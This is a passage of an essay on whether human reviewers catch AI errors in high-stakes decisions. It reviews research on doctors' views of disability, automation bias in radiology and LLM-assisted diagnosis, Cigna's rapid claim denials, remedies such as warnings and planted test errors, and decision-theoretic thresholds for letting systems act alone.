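Imagination is especially unreliable for some experiences. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that, for example, people can't work out in advance how good having a first child will be for them, because it teaches them something they could not have learned beforehand and can also change what they care about. Becoming paralysed is plausibly another such experience. A doctor who imagines it may picture the first week, with all its losses, and not the tenth year, when the person has a job, a family and different priorities. Paul is mainly concerned with people choosing for themselves, but a doctor judging someone else's life can ask people who live that way.

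Many doctors seem to have a low opinion of life with a disability. Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues surveyed 714 practising American doctors for *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (2021) and found that 82.4% thought people with significant disability had a worse quality of life than other people. Disabled people themselves generally report a good or excellent quality of life, equal to other people's or only slightly lower, according to *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education*, a 2025 review.

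These findings conflict less than they appear to. Iezzoni and colleagues counted "a little worse" together with "a lot worse", and a doctor who chose "a little worse" could be right about the average. Some disabled people also report much worse lives. In *Associations of ADL and IADL disability with physical and mental dimensions of quality of life* (2018), people aged 75 and over who had trouble with everyday tasks scored 58.7 on average for mental quality of life, against 79.9 for those who did not. Earlier research reviewed in *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* (2024) suggests that becoming disabled can lower well-being, for some people over the long term.

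Comparing answers about the same condition gives stronger evidence. In *Surrogate Wars* (2025), the bioethicist Autumn Fiester reports that only 18% of doctors imagined they would be glad to be alive with a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of patients who had such an injury were glad. Fiester credits these figures to Iezzoni and colleagues, but their survey doesn't contain them. The figures appear to come from a 1994 study of emergency care staff, so they are old, and they leave out patients who had died or were too ill to answer. Their absence seems unlikely to explain a difference of 74 percentage points.

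Being close to a disabled person doesn't seem to correct the mistake. Among the doctors who had a significant disability or a disabled relative, 84.0% rated disabled people's quality of life as worse, compared with 81.7% of the others. Iezzoni and colleagues counted those two groups together, so the figure can't show what disabled doctors alone think. But studies of relatives and carers have had similar results. In *Quality of Life in Individuals with Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities* (2023), participants rated their own quality of life higher than their relatives or carers did.

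People can still be wrong about their own lives. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* (2023), a review of 39 studies, found the same gap between people's ratings of their own lives and the ratings others gave. It suggests that adults with Down syndrome may be content partly because they have little other experience to compare with their own. Someone who has spent 30 years in a bad institution may also say that life there is fine. An outsider can sometimes see what that person is missing, such as a device that would help them speak. But the outsider's experience is limited too, because it doesn't include living that life. The person's own report is therefore the best evidence of how their life feels, although it may not show how much better it could be.

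People who have felt pain can still fail to notice it in others. Iezzoni and colleagues describe doctors who wrongly believed that no patient with a spinal cord injury can feel pain below the injury. They refused to numb the skin before procedures there, and some patients were in agony. These doctors knew what pain was like, but they didn't know that some of these patients could feel it. They could have learned this by asking their patients, and a machine could have learned it by reading what patients had written.

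### People whose feelings others fail to see

Asking works only if the reviewer thinks the answer means something. Van Grunsven (2021), in *Enactivism and the Paradox of Moral Perception*, distinguishes two ways people misperceive one another. The first, particular moral misperception, is misreading what a person feels or intends. For example, a hiring committee might mistake a woman's calm confidence for contempt. The second, categorial moral misperception, is failing to see that a person has a rich inner life at all. Either becomes a moral failure when it harms the person and comes from ignorance the observer could have corrected.

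Van Grunsven's main example is autism. Many autistic people rock, hum or flap their hands. Observers have often dismissed this as a meaningless symptom, and van Grunsven quotes a description of an autistic person as "a dead soul in a living body". But some autistic people say that they flap with open hands and outstretched arms when they are happy, and with their hands lower and closer to the body when they are upset. An observer who doesn't know this may misread the feeling. An observer who accepts the theory that autistic people have no awareness of minds, including their own, may not look for a feeling at all.

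The misunderstanding may run in both directions, a controversial idea that researchers call the double empathy problem. *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) defends it against critics who questioned how well researchers had derived and tested it.

This is a serious problem for Ford's proposal. Suppose a hospital trains a system to detect distress from nurses' notes, and the nurses usually described hand-flapping as "agitated" or left it out. The system will learn to do the same. If a nurse from that ward checks its output, the nurse will probably agree with it because they share a blind spot. A human check adds most when the person's mistakes differ from the machine's. The nurse would also need to see that there was someone there to recognise before giving the patient the recognition respect that Susienka asks for.

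Van Grunsven thinks people can get better at this, since autistic people have published many accounts of their lives and attentive observers can learn to read unfamiliar expressions. A hospital could train its reviewers this way, and could also bring in reviewers who don't need the training because they have lived with the condition.

### Bringing in the people affected

Gautam and colleagues propose a framework for using lived experience at every stage of an AI system's development, and not just when someone reviews its output:

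- **Defining the problem.** Developers hold workshops with the people affected before they decide what to build. Tools that look for depression in social media posts often misread LGBTQ+ and neurodivergent users, who may express distress in other ways than the developers expected.
- **Collecting and labelling data.** People who know the subject from their own lives help to decide what to include and how to label it. In the Masakhane project on African languages, native speakers label and check the data.
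- **Designing the model.** Users' accounts of being excluded or misunderstood help to settle what a goal such as fairness means in this case.
- **Testing.** The people affected try the system out. Tests with a wider range of speakers showed that speech recognition made many more mistakes with Black speakers.
- **Monitoring.** After launch, people report problems through diaries or community reporting tools.

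They add that policies can require this kind of participation and make public agencies disclose how their systems may affect people's rights.

The framework would put the right knowledge into a system earlier than a final reviewer could. However, Gautam and colleagues illustrate it mostly with other researchers' past projects and don't test whether teams that follow it build systems that make fewer mistakes. They also count both the doctor who operates a medical chatbot and the patient who talks to it as "users". The two may disagree about what the patient's life is like, and a team could consult many users but hear only from doctors.

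In *Walking and Talking, Rocking and Rolling*, Shew and van Grunsven (2024) explain how participation can go wrong even when the right people take part. Researchers often bring disabled people in as testers after deciding on a device's main features, or even after deciding to build it. A tester who joins then can say that a button is too small, but not that nobody needs the device. Shew and van Grunsven also warn of "experiential extraction", in which researchers take people's stories as anonymous data and give them no credit and no say in the project.

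### A score for scarce ventilators

In 2020, American states wrote rules for rationing ventilators and intensive care beds in case they ran short during the pandemic. Iezzoni and colleagues note that some explicitly excluded disabled people. That March, the federal health department's civil rights office warned against denying anyone care because of stereotypes or "assessments of quality of life".

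Doctors can make such assessments without any written rule. *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* (Stahl, 2025) discusses Michael Hickson, who was paralysed and had a brain injury. He caught Covid-19 in 2020 and died after his doctors decided not to put him on a ventilator. His wife recorded a conversation in which a doctor told her that aggressive treatment would be futile because Hickson didn't have much quality of life, and confirmed that this referred to his disabilities. She thought her husband's life was good. Stahl points out that nobody knows whether a ventilator would have saved him.

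Suppose that a hospital builds the same judgment into software. When ventilators run short, the system multiplies each patient's chance of surviving on one by the years of life they could then expect and by a "quality weight" between 0 and 1. The patient with the higher score goes first, once a doctor approves. The developers got the weights by asking doctors to imagine living with various conditions, and the doctors' answers put life in a wheelchair at 0.6. Two patients need the last ventilator:

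| Patient | Chance of survival | Expected years | Quality weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | 70% | 20 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| Patient without a disability | 60% | 20 | 1.0 | 12.0 |

The wheelchair user is more likely to survive but loses the ventilator. Without the quality weight, he would win by 14 to 12. If the developers had asked wheelchair users and arrived at a weight of 0.9, he would still win, by 12.6 to 12.

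Ford's concession applies to part of this score. The hospital can check the survival estimates against what happens to patients, so it doesn't matter that the system has never been ill. But the hospital can't check the 0.6 this way, because only the people living that life know what it is like.

The doctor who approves the ranking is well placed to catch mistakes about an individual patient. If the system has taken a lung disease diagnosis from somebody else's record, the doctor may notice that the patient's scan is clear. The doctor is much less likely to question the 0.6, because it came from people whose training and lives are similar to the doctor's own, and so a ranking that puts the wheelchair user second may look right.

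A panel of patients that included wheelchair users would probably object to the 0.6 immediately. They might also ask why the hospital is weighing quality of life at all, since a person who enjoys life less doesn't obviously have a weaker claim to be saved. According to Stahl, Texas law bars hospitals from considering quality of life in a related decision, whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. But the panel wouldn't see the mixed-up lung record, and it couldn't tell whether 70% was the right chance of survival. It may also leave out people who can't speak or travel to meetings. It also can't decide for each patient. Stahl warns that a disabled person may believe doctors undervalue their life and still not want the most aggressive treatment, so someone has to ask the patient or, failing that, whoever knows the patient's wishes.

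An outcome audit looks for patterns across many cases. Suppose it covers 200 patients, half of them disabled, whom the system gave a 60% to 70% chance of survival. If 70 of the 100 non-disabled patients got ventilators and only 40 of the disabled patients did, something other than predicted survival is affecting the decisions. The audit could also show that disabled patients on ventilators survive more often than the system predicts, which the doctor and the panel would probably not notice.

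But the audit's result depends on what it measures. If the hospital measures success in years of life multiplied by the same quality weights, the system will look excellent, because by that measure every ventilator it withheld from a wheelchair user did more good elsewhere. The audit also can't show how the patients who were refused ventilators would have fared with them, and it finds the pattern only after some of those patients have died. The hospital could avoid some of those deaths by testing the score on old records before using it on anyone, and by letting the patient panel help choose what the audit measures.

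## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The doctor who approves the ventilator ranking is supposed to notice when the system has used another patient's lung diagnosis. Ford's proposal depends on reviewers catching such mistakes. Researchers can test whether reviewers do by giving people a task with advice from a machine, then comparing the results with how the people and the machine each do alone.

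If doctors with an AI system do better than doctors without one, the machine has improved the doctors' work. To show that the doctors also improve on the machine's work, a study must find that doctor and machine together do better than the machine alone. A hospital that keeps a doctor in the loop to catch errors assumes that they do.

### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, the machine alone, and the two together. People with a machine did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two did better alone. A difference of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

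That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the machine, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the machine was better, adding people worsened the results by 0.54. One team got both results with the same set-up. When judging fake hotel reviews, the machine was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, the machine was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine.

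If that is right, reviewers help most where the machine is weaker than they are and may do harm where it is stronger. As machines improve, they will be stronger than reviewers at more tasks. The results were also worse for decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, than for creative work such as writing, and nearly all high-stakes reviews are decisions.

The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for new studies, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of the work. By October 2026 the analysis covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters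 had measured the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI did separate parts of the work, although the analysis can't show that the split was the cause.

A reviewer improves on a machine's accuracy only by correcting more wrong answers than the number of right answers they change to wrong ones. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives this mathematically and tests it on seven clinical datasets. Gains depended on people and machines correcting each other's mistakes, and people could add little when the machine was already very accurate.

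It also helps if the reviewer and the machine make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled answers from doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because their errors tended to cancel out. But pooling counts each diagnosis as a separate vote, while a reviewer in a clinic usually sees the machine's answer before deciding whether to accept it, so the two opinions are no longer independent.

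### Doctors who get wrong advice

Experimenters plant mistakes to see what reviewers do when the machine is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale, and a supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

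| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is probably smaller in a clinic, because real products are wrong much less often than this one was, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers in the study. The study also compared right suggestions only with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 scans the radiologists would have rated correctly without a suggestion.

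*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a smaller experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The AI had marked nothing on those scans, and the readers seem to have taken that as an all-clear.

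Experience helps reviewers more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who checked brain scans for bulging arteries. Of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% normal without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% normal either way. The problem isn't limited to advice from machines, since Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

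Studies of language models have also found that doctors can fail to benefit from an adviser that is better than they are. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. All could use the usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and newer models have long since overtaken it.

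Doctors have done better in later trials. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed. Seventy doctors took part. Those using the system scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first, against 75% with ordinary resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the doctors who used it. So a better design brought the doctors up to about the AI's level, but there was still no sign that adding a doctor improved on the AI alone.

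Neither trial included deliberate errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 trial in Pakistan that did. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they were free to ignore the advice. Half saw ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9%. The rest saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. The course didn't fully protect the doctors from these errors. It may still have helped, but the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison.

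*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes an AI system made itself, rather than planted ones. Forty-six doctors answered questions about skin disease, then could revise their answers after seeing the system's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

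By those measures the system was a success, but the doctors, as its reviewers, caught about a third of its mistakes. The system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those. In the other 644 decisions the system was right, and the doctors still ended up wrong in 67. The system alone would have been right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more often than the doctors who had its help.

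Much of the harm came from the citations. When the doctor started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and the system ran on an open model weaker than today's best. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might look just as well supported.

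Doctors may be more careful with real patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, a statistical classifier couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who hadn't. This suggests that the doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show that they caught the chatbot's errors, because doctors who ignored the assessments would have produced the same result.

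### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence for working with AI comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that system or to one supported by AI. According to Lund University, the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

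AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which would have increased if the quality of screening had fallen. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard-reading group, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm.

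This study was far larger than any of the experiments with planted errors, and it took place in real clinics. It shows that radiologists with AI can do better than two radiologists without it. But no group had its scans read by the AI alone, so the results don't show whether the radiologists made the AI's readings better or worse, or how many of its mistakes they caught. The trial also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers found would never have caused harm.

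The division of labour may explain part of the success. The software decided how many people should look at each scan, without anyone approving the decision, so the radiologists spent more of their time on the scans most likely to show cancer. Sánchez suggests another reason: a radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot, while checking a diagnosis in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the contrast between mammography and the early language model results. If it is right, mistakes in legal or moral advice will also be hard for reviewers to catch, because such advice is mostly fluent prose.

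### How checking breaks down

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a reviewer follows the machine without looking at the evidence against it. In the strong form, the reviewer sees that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Suppose a system classifies a lump in a patient's lung as benign. A radiologist who accepts this without examining the scan shows the weak form. One who sees the lump's spiky edges, knows that the patient smokes heavily and still sends the patient home shows the strong form.

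Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as something like negligence. They find the strong form more troubling, because the reviewer has stopped treating their own judgement as a reason to act. Their examples include a 1992 flight simulator experiment in which an automatic checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. A quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

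Deferring to the system isn't always irrational, though. A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis and knows that the system is usually right may do better on average by accepting its answer. But a doctor who reasons this way every time will never catch an error, which is what the hospital pays a reviewer to do.

Some reviewers miss mistakes because their workload makes checking impossible. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count these cases as bias, and the fault lies with whoever set the workload. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, point out that AI can make doctors more tired if it gives them too many alerts or too many approvals that feel like rubber-stamping.

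Rare errors are hard to catch, even with plenty of time. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer whose machine is wrong once in a hundred cases is in a similar position, and one whose machine is wrong once in a thousand may be worse off. The mistakes planted for the radiologists were easy to find in this respect, because they appeared in three cases out of ten.

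The case for human review is strongest when the reviewer has information that the machine lacks. Janhonen and colleagues describe a patient who can't walk properly even on level ground. An algorithm working from the medical record might conclude that the patient can go home and have physiotherapy there, because the record doesn't show that the patient lives up several flights of stairs. A nurse who has talked to the patient would catch this immediately, but a reviewer who sees only the same record would not.

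A single case cannot show that a system performs badly overall. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that, in an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been seeing its alerts one patient at a time, which made its error rate hard to estimate.

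Employers can also make disagreement harder. If a doctor must write a page to reject a recommendation but can accept it with one click, accepting is easier, and auditors who question every override add to the pressure. The law doesn't clearly encourage disagreement either. Sánchez notes that doctors might be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one. A doctor who expects blame in either case may feel safer agreeing with the machine.

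Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to check the machine. In a 2025 study that Sánchez discusses, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

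Something other than lost skill may explain part of this large, rapid drop. The patients may have differed, and nobody had randomly assigned doctors to use the AI. Learning with AI may even build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with such a system later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, although the study covered only six doctors. It seems plausible that an aid teaches beginners what to look for and lets experts look less carefully, but this evidence is too thin to establish either effect.

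### Signing without reading

The most extreme failures happen simply because reviewers don't examine the cases. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims for tests or treatments that Cigna didn't cover for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit."

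Cigna replied that the software only matched billing codes and involved no AI. It said the process covered common, low-cost procedures and helped pay doctors faster. It also said the review took place after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care.

The last point matters, because a patient who has had the test is much better off than one who can't get it, even if a bill follows. But the reply doesn't explain what the doctors' signatures were for. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. If matching codes decides these claims reliably, Cigna could say that the software decides them and defend its accuracy. If it doesn't, nobody can find the mistakes in 1.2 seconds. Either way, the software made the decisions, and the doctors had only formal authority over them.

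Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight encourage this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer any complaint about accuracy or fairness by pointing out that a person has the last word. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of whoever chose the system.

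Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the proposal.

Green's argument is convincing against any rule that a signature can satisfy. If the system is going to run anyway, such a rule can fairly be defended as better than no check, since even the doctors in Chanda's study caught a third of the mistakes. That defence fails if the agency was allowed to install the system because it promised human review, since the alternative was then a better system or none. Green's demand for evidence also doesn't count against human review everywhere, because the Swedish screening programme could meet much of it, at least for the claim that radiologists with AI do better than the old arrangement.

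### Remedies

One popular proposal is that people should form their own judgement before they see the machine's. Everett and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning doctors to see the AI's opinion first or to give their own first. Overall scores didn't differ significantly, but the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right, so the result shows more about how well doctors use good advice than about whether they resist bad advice.

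The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study had also answered first, yet many gave up right answers. Answering first does leave a record of the doctor's initial view, so a hospital can see whether a doctor who agrees with the machine had already reached the same view or switched to it. Designers also risk biasing the AI if they give it the doctor's answer along with the case. Transcripts from Everett and colleagues' trial suggested that seeing this answer influenced the AI's supposedly independent opinion.

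The evidence for warnings is better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). The lights were based on ratings from three other language models, so part of the doctors' help in catching mistakes came from other machines, and a mistake that all four models shared would presumably have got a green light.

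Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made doctors less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice didn't fix this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and may show why. Explanations were associated with gains when people also learned whether their answers had been right, and with losses when they didn't. The pattern is tentative, but it makes sense that people can't learn when to distrust a machine if they never find out when it was wrong. Many reviewers don't find out; an insurance doctor, for example, rarely hears what happened to a patient after a refusal.

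Planted test errors could supply that feedback. Airport security does something similar by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of bags and telling screeners afterwards whether they missed one. A hospital could mix a few known errors into a reviewer's queue to measure how many the reviewer catches and to make errors less rare. The medical trials planted errors to measure doctors, not to train them, so we can only guess whether the practice would make reviewers better at catching real AI mistakes. The hospital would also have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient and that the planted errors resembled the mistakes its system makes.

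A minimum time for each case would rule out what happened at Cigna. Two minutes for each of those 300,000 claims would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. An insurer facing that cost might decide to review fewer cases and review them properly. But a minimum time wouldn't ensure that reviewers pay attention. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, and the planted errors still misled them.

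It also matters what reviewers are accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people using automation made fewer errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy, but not if they were accountable only for another part of the task. A hospital that rewards doctors for getting through cases quickly shouldn't expect the same benefit.

Jovchevski's team at Delft University of Technology favours reflection machines, which Haselager and colleagues developed for medicine. A reflection machine shows the reviewer questions rather than an answer of its own, such as why the system might have recommended this, what else could explain the symptoms, and whether anything about this patient is unusual. The team pairs it with "defeaters", which display evidence against the recommendation. For the lung patient, a defeater might show the smoking history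 beside the word "benign".

These tools target the right problem, especially the strong form of automation bias, because they make it harder for reviewers to defer to the machine without thinking of a reason. No trial has shown that reviewers who use them catch more errors. Jovchevski and colleagues admit that the questions could become a formality, that too many defeaters could overwhelm people, and that neither tool is much use when a decision must be made within seconds.

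### When there is no time to check

Ford himself imagines such a situation, a mass-casualty triage in which waiting for a committee leads to more deaths. Suppose an earthquake leaves 300 people injured and a hospital has six surgeons. An AI system can rank the injured within seconds, but a committee of doctors needs half an hour to review the ranking. If eight people would bleed to death during that half hour and the committee's corrections would save three, five more people die if the hospital waits.

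The example shows that a person should not always have to approve a high-stakes decision first. Review takes time, and the delay sometimes does more harm than the mistakes that review would prevent. Having one exhausted doctor approve all 300 rankings in a minute would be no better, since it would repeat the Cigna arrangement with more at stake.

But the conclusion depends on the numbers. Suppose the system had learned from adults and ranked every child wrongly because it misread small children's naturally faster heartbeats. The committee might then save 20 people, and the hospital should wait. To know which kind of system it has before an earthquake, the hospital would need to have tested the system on records of earlier disasters, with children among the patients.

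A committee is also an unusually slow alternative. In a real disaster, a medic often sorts the injured by looking at each one for less than a minute. To justify replacing that medic, the system has to do better than the medic's quick judgement, which is harder than being faster than a committee. The system's ranking could also take effect at once while medics walked among the injured and could move up anyone who looked worse than their score.

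The committee can do its work months earlier. Doctors, patients and the public can debate in advance whether a child should go before an adult with the same chance of survival, and the system can then apply their answer in an emergency, when there is no time to review each case. Most high-stakes decisions do leave time for review; a parole board, for example, can usually take another day to read the file.

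## How good must a machine be before it decides alone?

Even when a parole board has another day to read a file, it must decide whether more review is worthwhile, because review takes time, misses some errors and introduces new ones. An organisation that uses AI therefore needs a threshold for independence, meaning the conditions a system must meet before it may decide without case-by-case approval. For decisions that no "never" criterion rules out, setting this threshold is largely a matter of arithmetic, and engineers worked out the core of it decades ago.

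### When to act and when to ask

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can either answer or pass the case on. The system should pass the case on when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the loss from an error, is greater than the loss from passing it on. If a handover is one-fifth as bad as an error, the system should answer only when its confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, is above 80%. It doesn't need to know how far above 80% its confidence is, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

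Suppose that, for the patient whose lisinopril is running out, a wrong renewal does $50,000 of harm on average and a doctor's review costs $40. The review then costs 0.08% as much as an error, so under Chow's rule the system may renew alone only if its confidence is above 99.92%.

In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived a threshold for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and guessed whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants help or doesn't, and the program either acts or does nothing. The gain is how much better it is to act than to do nothing when the user wants help. The loss is how much worse it is to act than to do nothing when the user doesn't. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the program should act when

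p × gain > (1 − p) × loss, which is the same as p > loss ÷ (loss + gain).

If a wrong action loses 99 and a right one gains 1, the threshold is 99 ÷ 100, or 0.99. The formula also gives the ratio of loss to gain that a threshold implies. A clinic that lets its software renew prescriptions at 95% confidence is implicitly treating a wrong renewal as 19 times as bad as a right one is good.

High stakes don't always require a high confidence threshold. A few days without lisinopril usually do little harm, so renewing it promptly gains little and the threshold is high. But a patient with type 1 diabetes who runs out of insulin can die within days. If a correct renewal would do as much good as a wrong one would do harm, the system should renew whenever it is more than 50% confident that renewing is correct, provided that the only alternative is to do nothing.

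The system can usually ask someone instead. Horvitz added this option and got two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting. Suppose that asking a doctor about the lisinopril gains 0.6 instead of 1 if renewal is right, because the answer comes late, and loses 0.4 in wasted time if renewal is wrong. The system should then do nothing below 40% confidence that renewal is right, ask between 40% and 99.6%, and act above that. The option to ask raises the threshold for acting from 99% to 99.6%, because acting now has to be better than asking, not just doing nothing.

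The thresholds also depend on circumstances. Horvitz noted that an unwanted interruption is worse when the user is concentrating, and that a missed chance to help is worse when the user is in a hurry. A clinic might accept a lower threshold on the Friday before a holiday, when no doctor will answer until Tuesday.

All of this assumes that the system's confidence is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Suppose a system reports 99% confidence for a group of patients but is right about only 95% of them. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 99, the clinic expects to break even on these renewals but loses an average of 4 on each. Before using any confidence threshold, the clinic should check how often the system is right when it reports 99%.

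### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every handover, whoever receives the case. If the system is 70% confident and the doctor would be right only 60% of the time, a handover makes a wrong decision more likely. Madras and colleagues addressed this problem in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) by introducing learning to defer, in which a system learns from past cases when to decide and when to hand a case to a particular expert. When all errors are equally bad, the ideal rule is to hand over a case whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the system.

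*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) notes that the human is "bypassed entirely" in the cases such a system decides itself. It contrasts this with designs in which a person always decides and the system only chooses what information to show them.

It is hard to tell which cases a person would decide better than the machine. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that the part of the system that assigns cases must be accurate enough to identify which ones each handles better, and that it will probably fall short when the person uses information the system can't observe. For example, a nurse might know that a patient lives up several flights of stairs, but the system would have no reason to send her that case if the medical record doesn't mention the stairs. Learning to defer therefore works worst on the cases where human review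 would help most. A hospital could reduce this problem by letting nurses claim cases themselves, in addition to those the system assigns them.

### When does review pay?

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A clinic has a system that issues prescription renewals and refusals, and it wants to know whether a doctor should check each one. It needs five numbers:

- e is the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong.
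- c is the share of those errors that the doctor catches.
- f is the share of correct outputs that the doctor wrongly overturns.
- L is the harm done by each wrong decision, in dollars.
- r is the cost of reviewing one case.

In an average case, the doctor prevents c × e errors and adds f × (1 − e) new ones. Review pays when

L[ce − f(1 − e)] > r.

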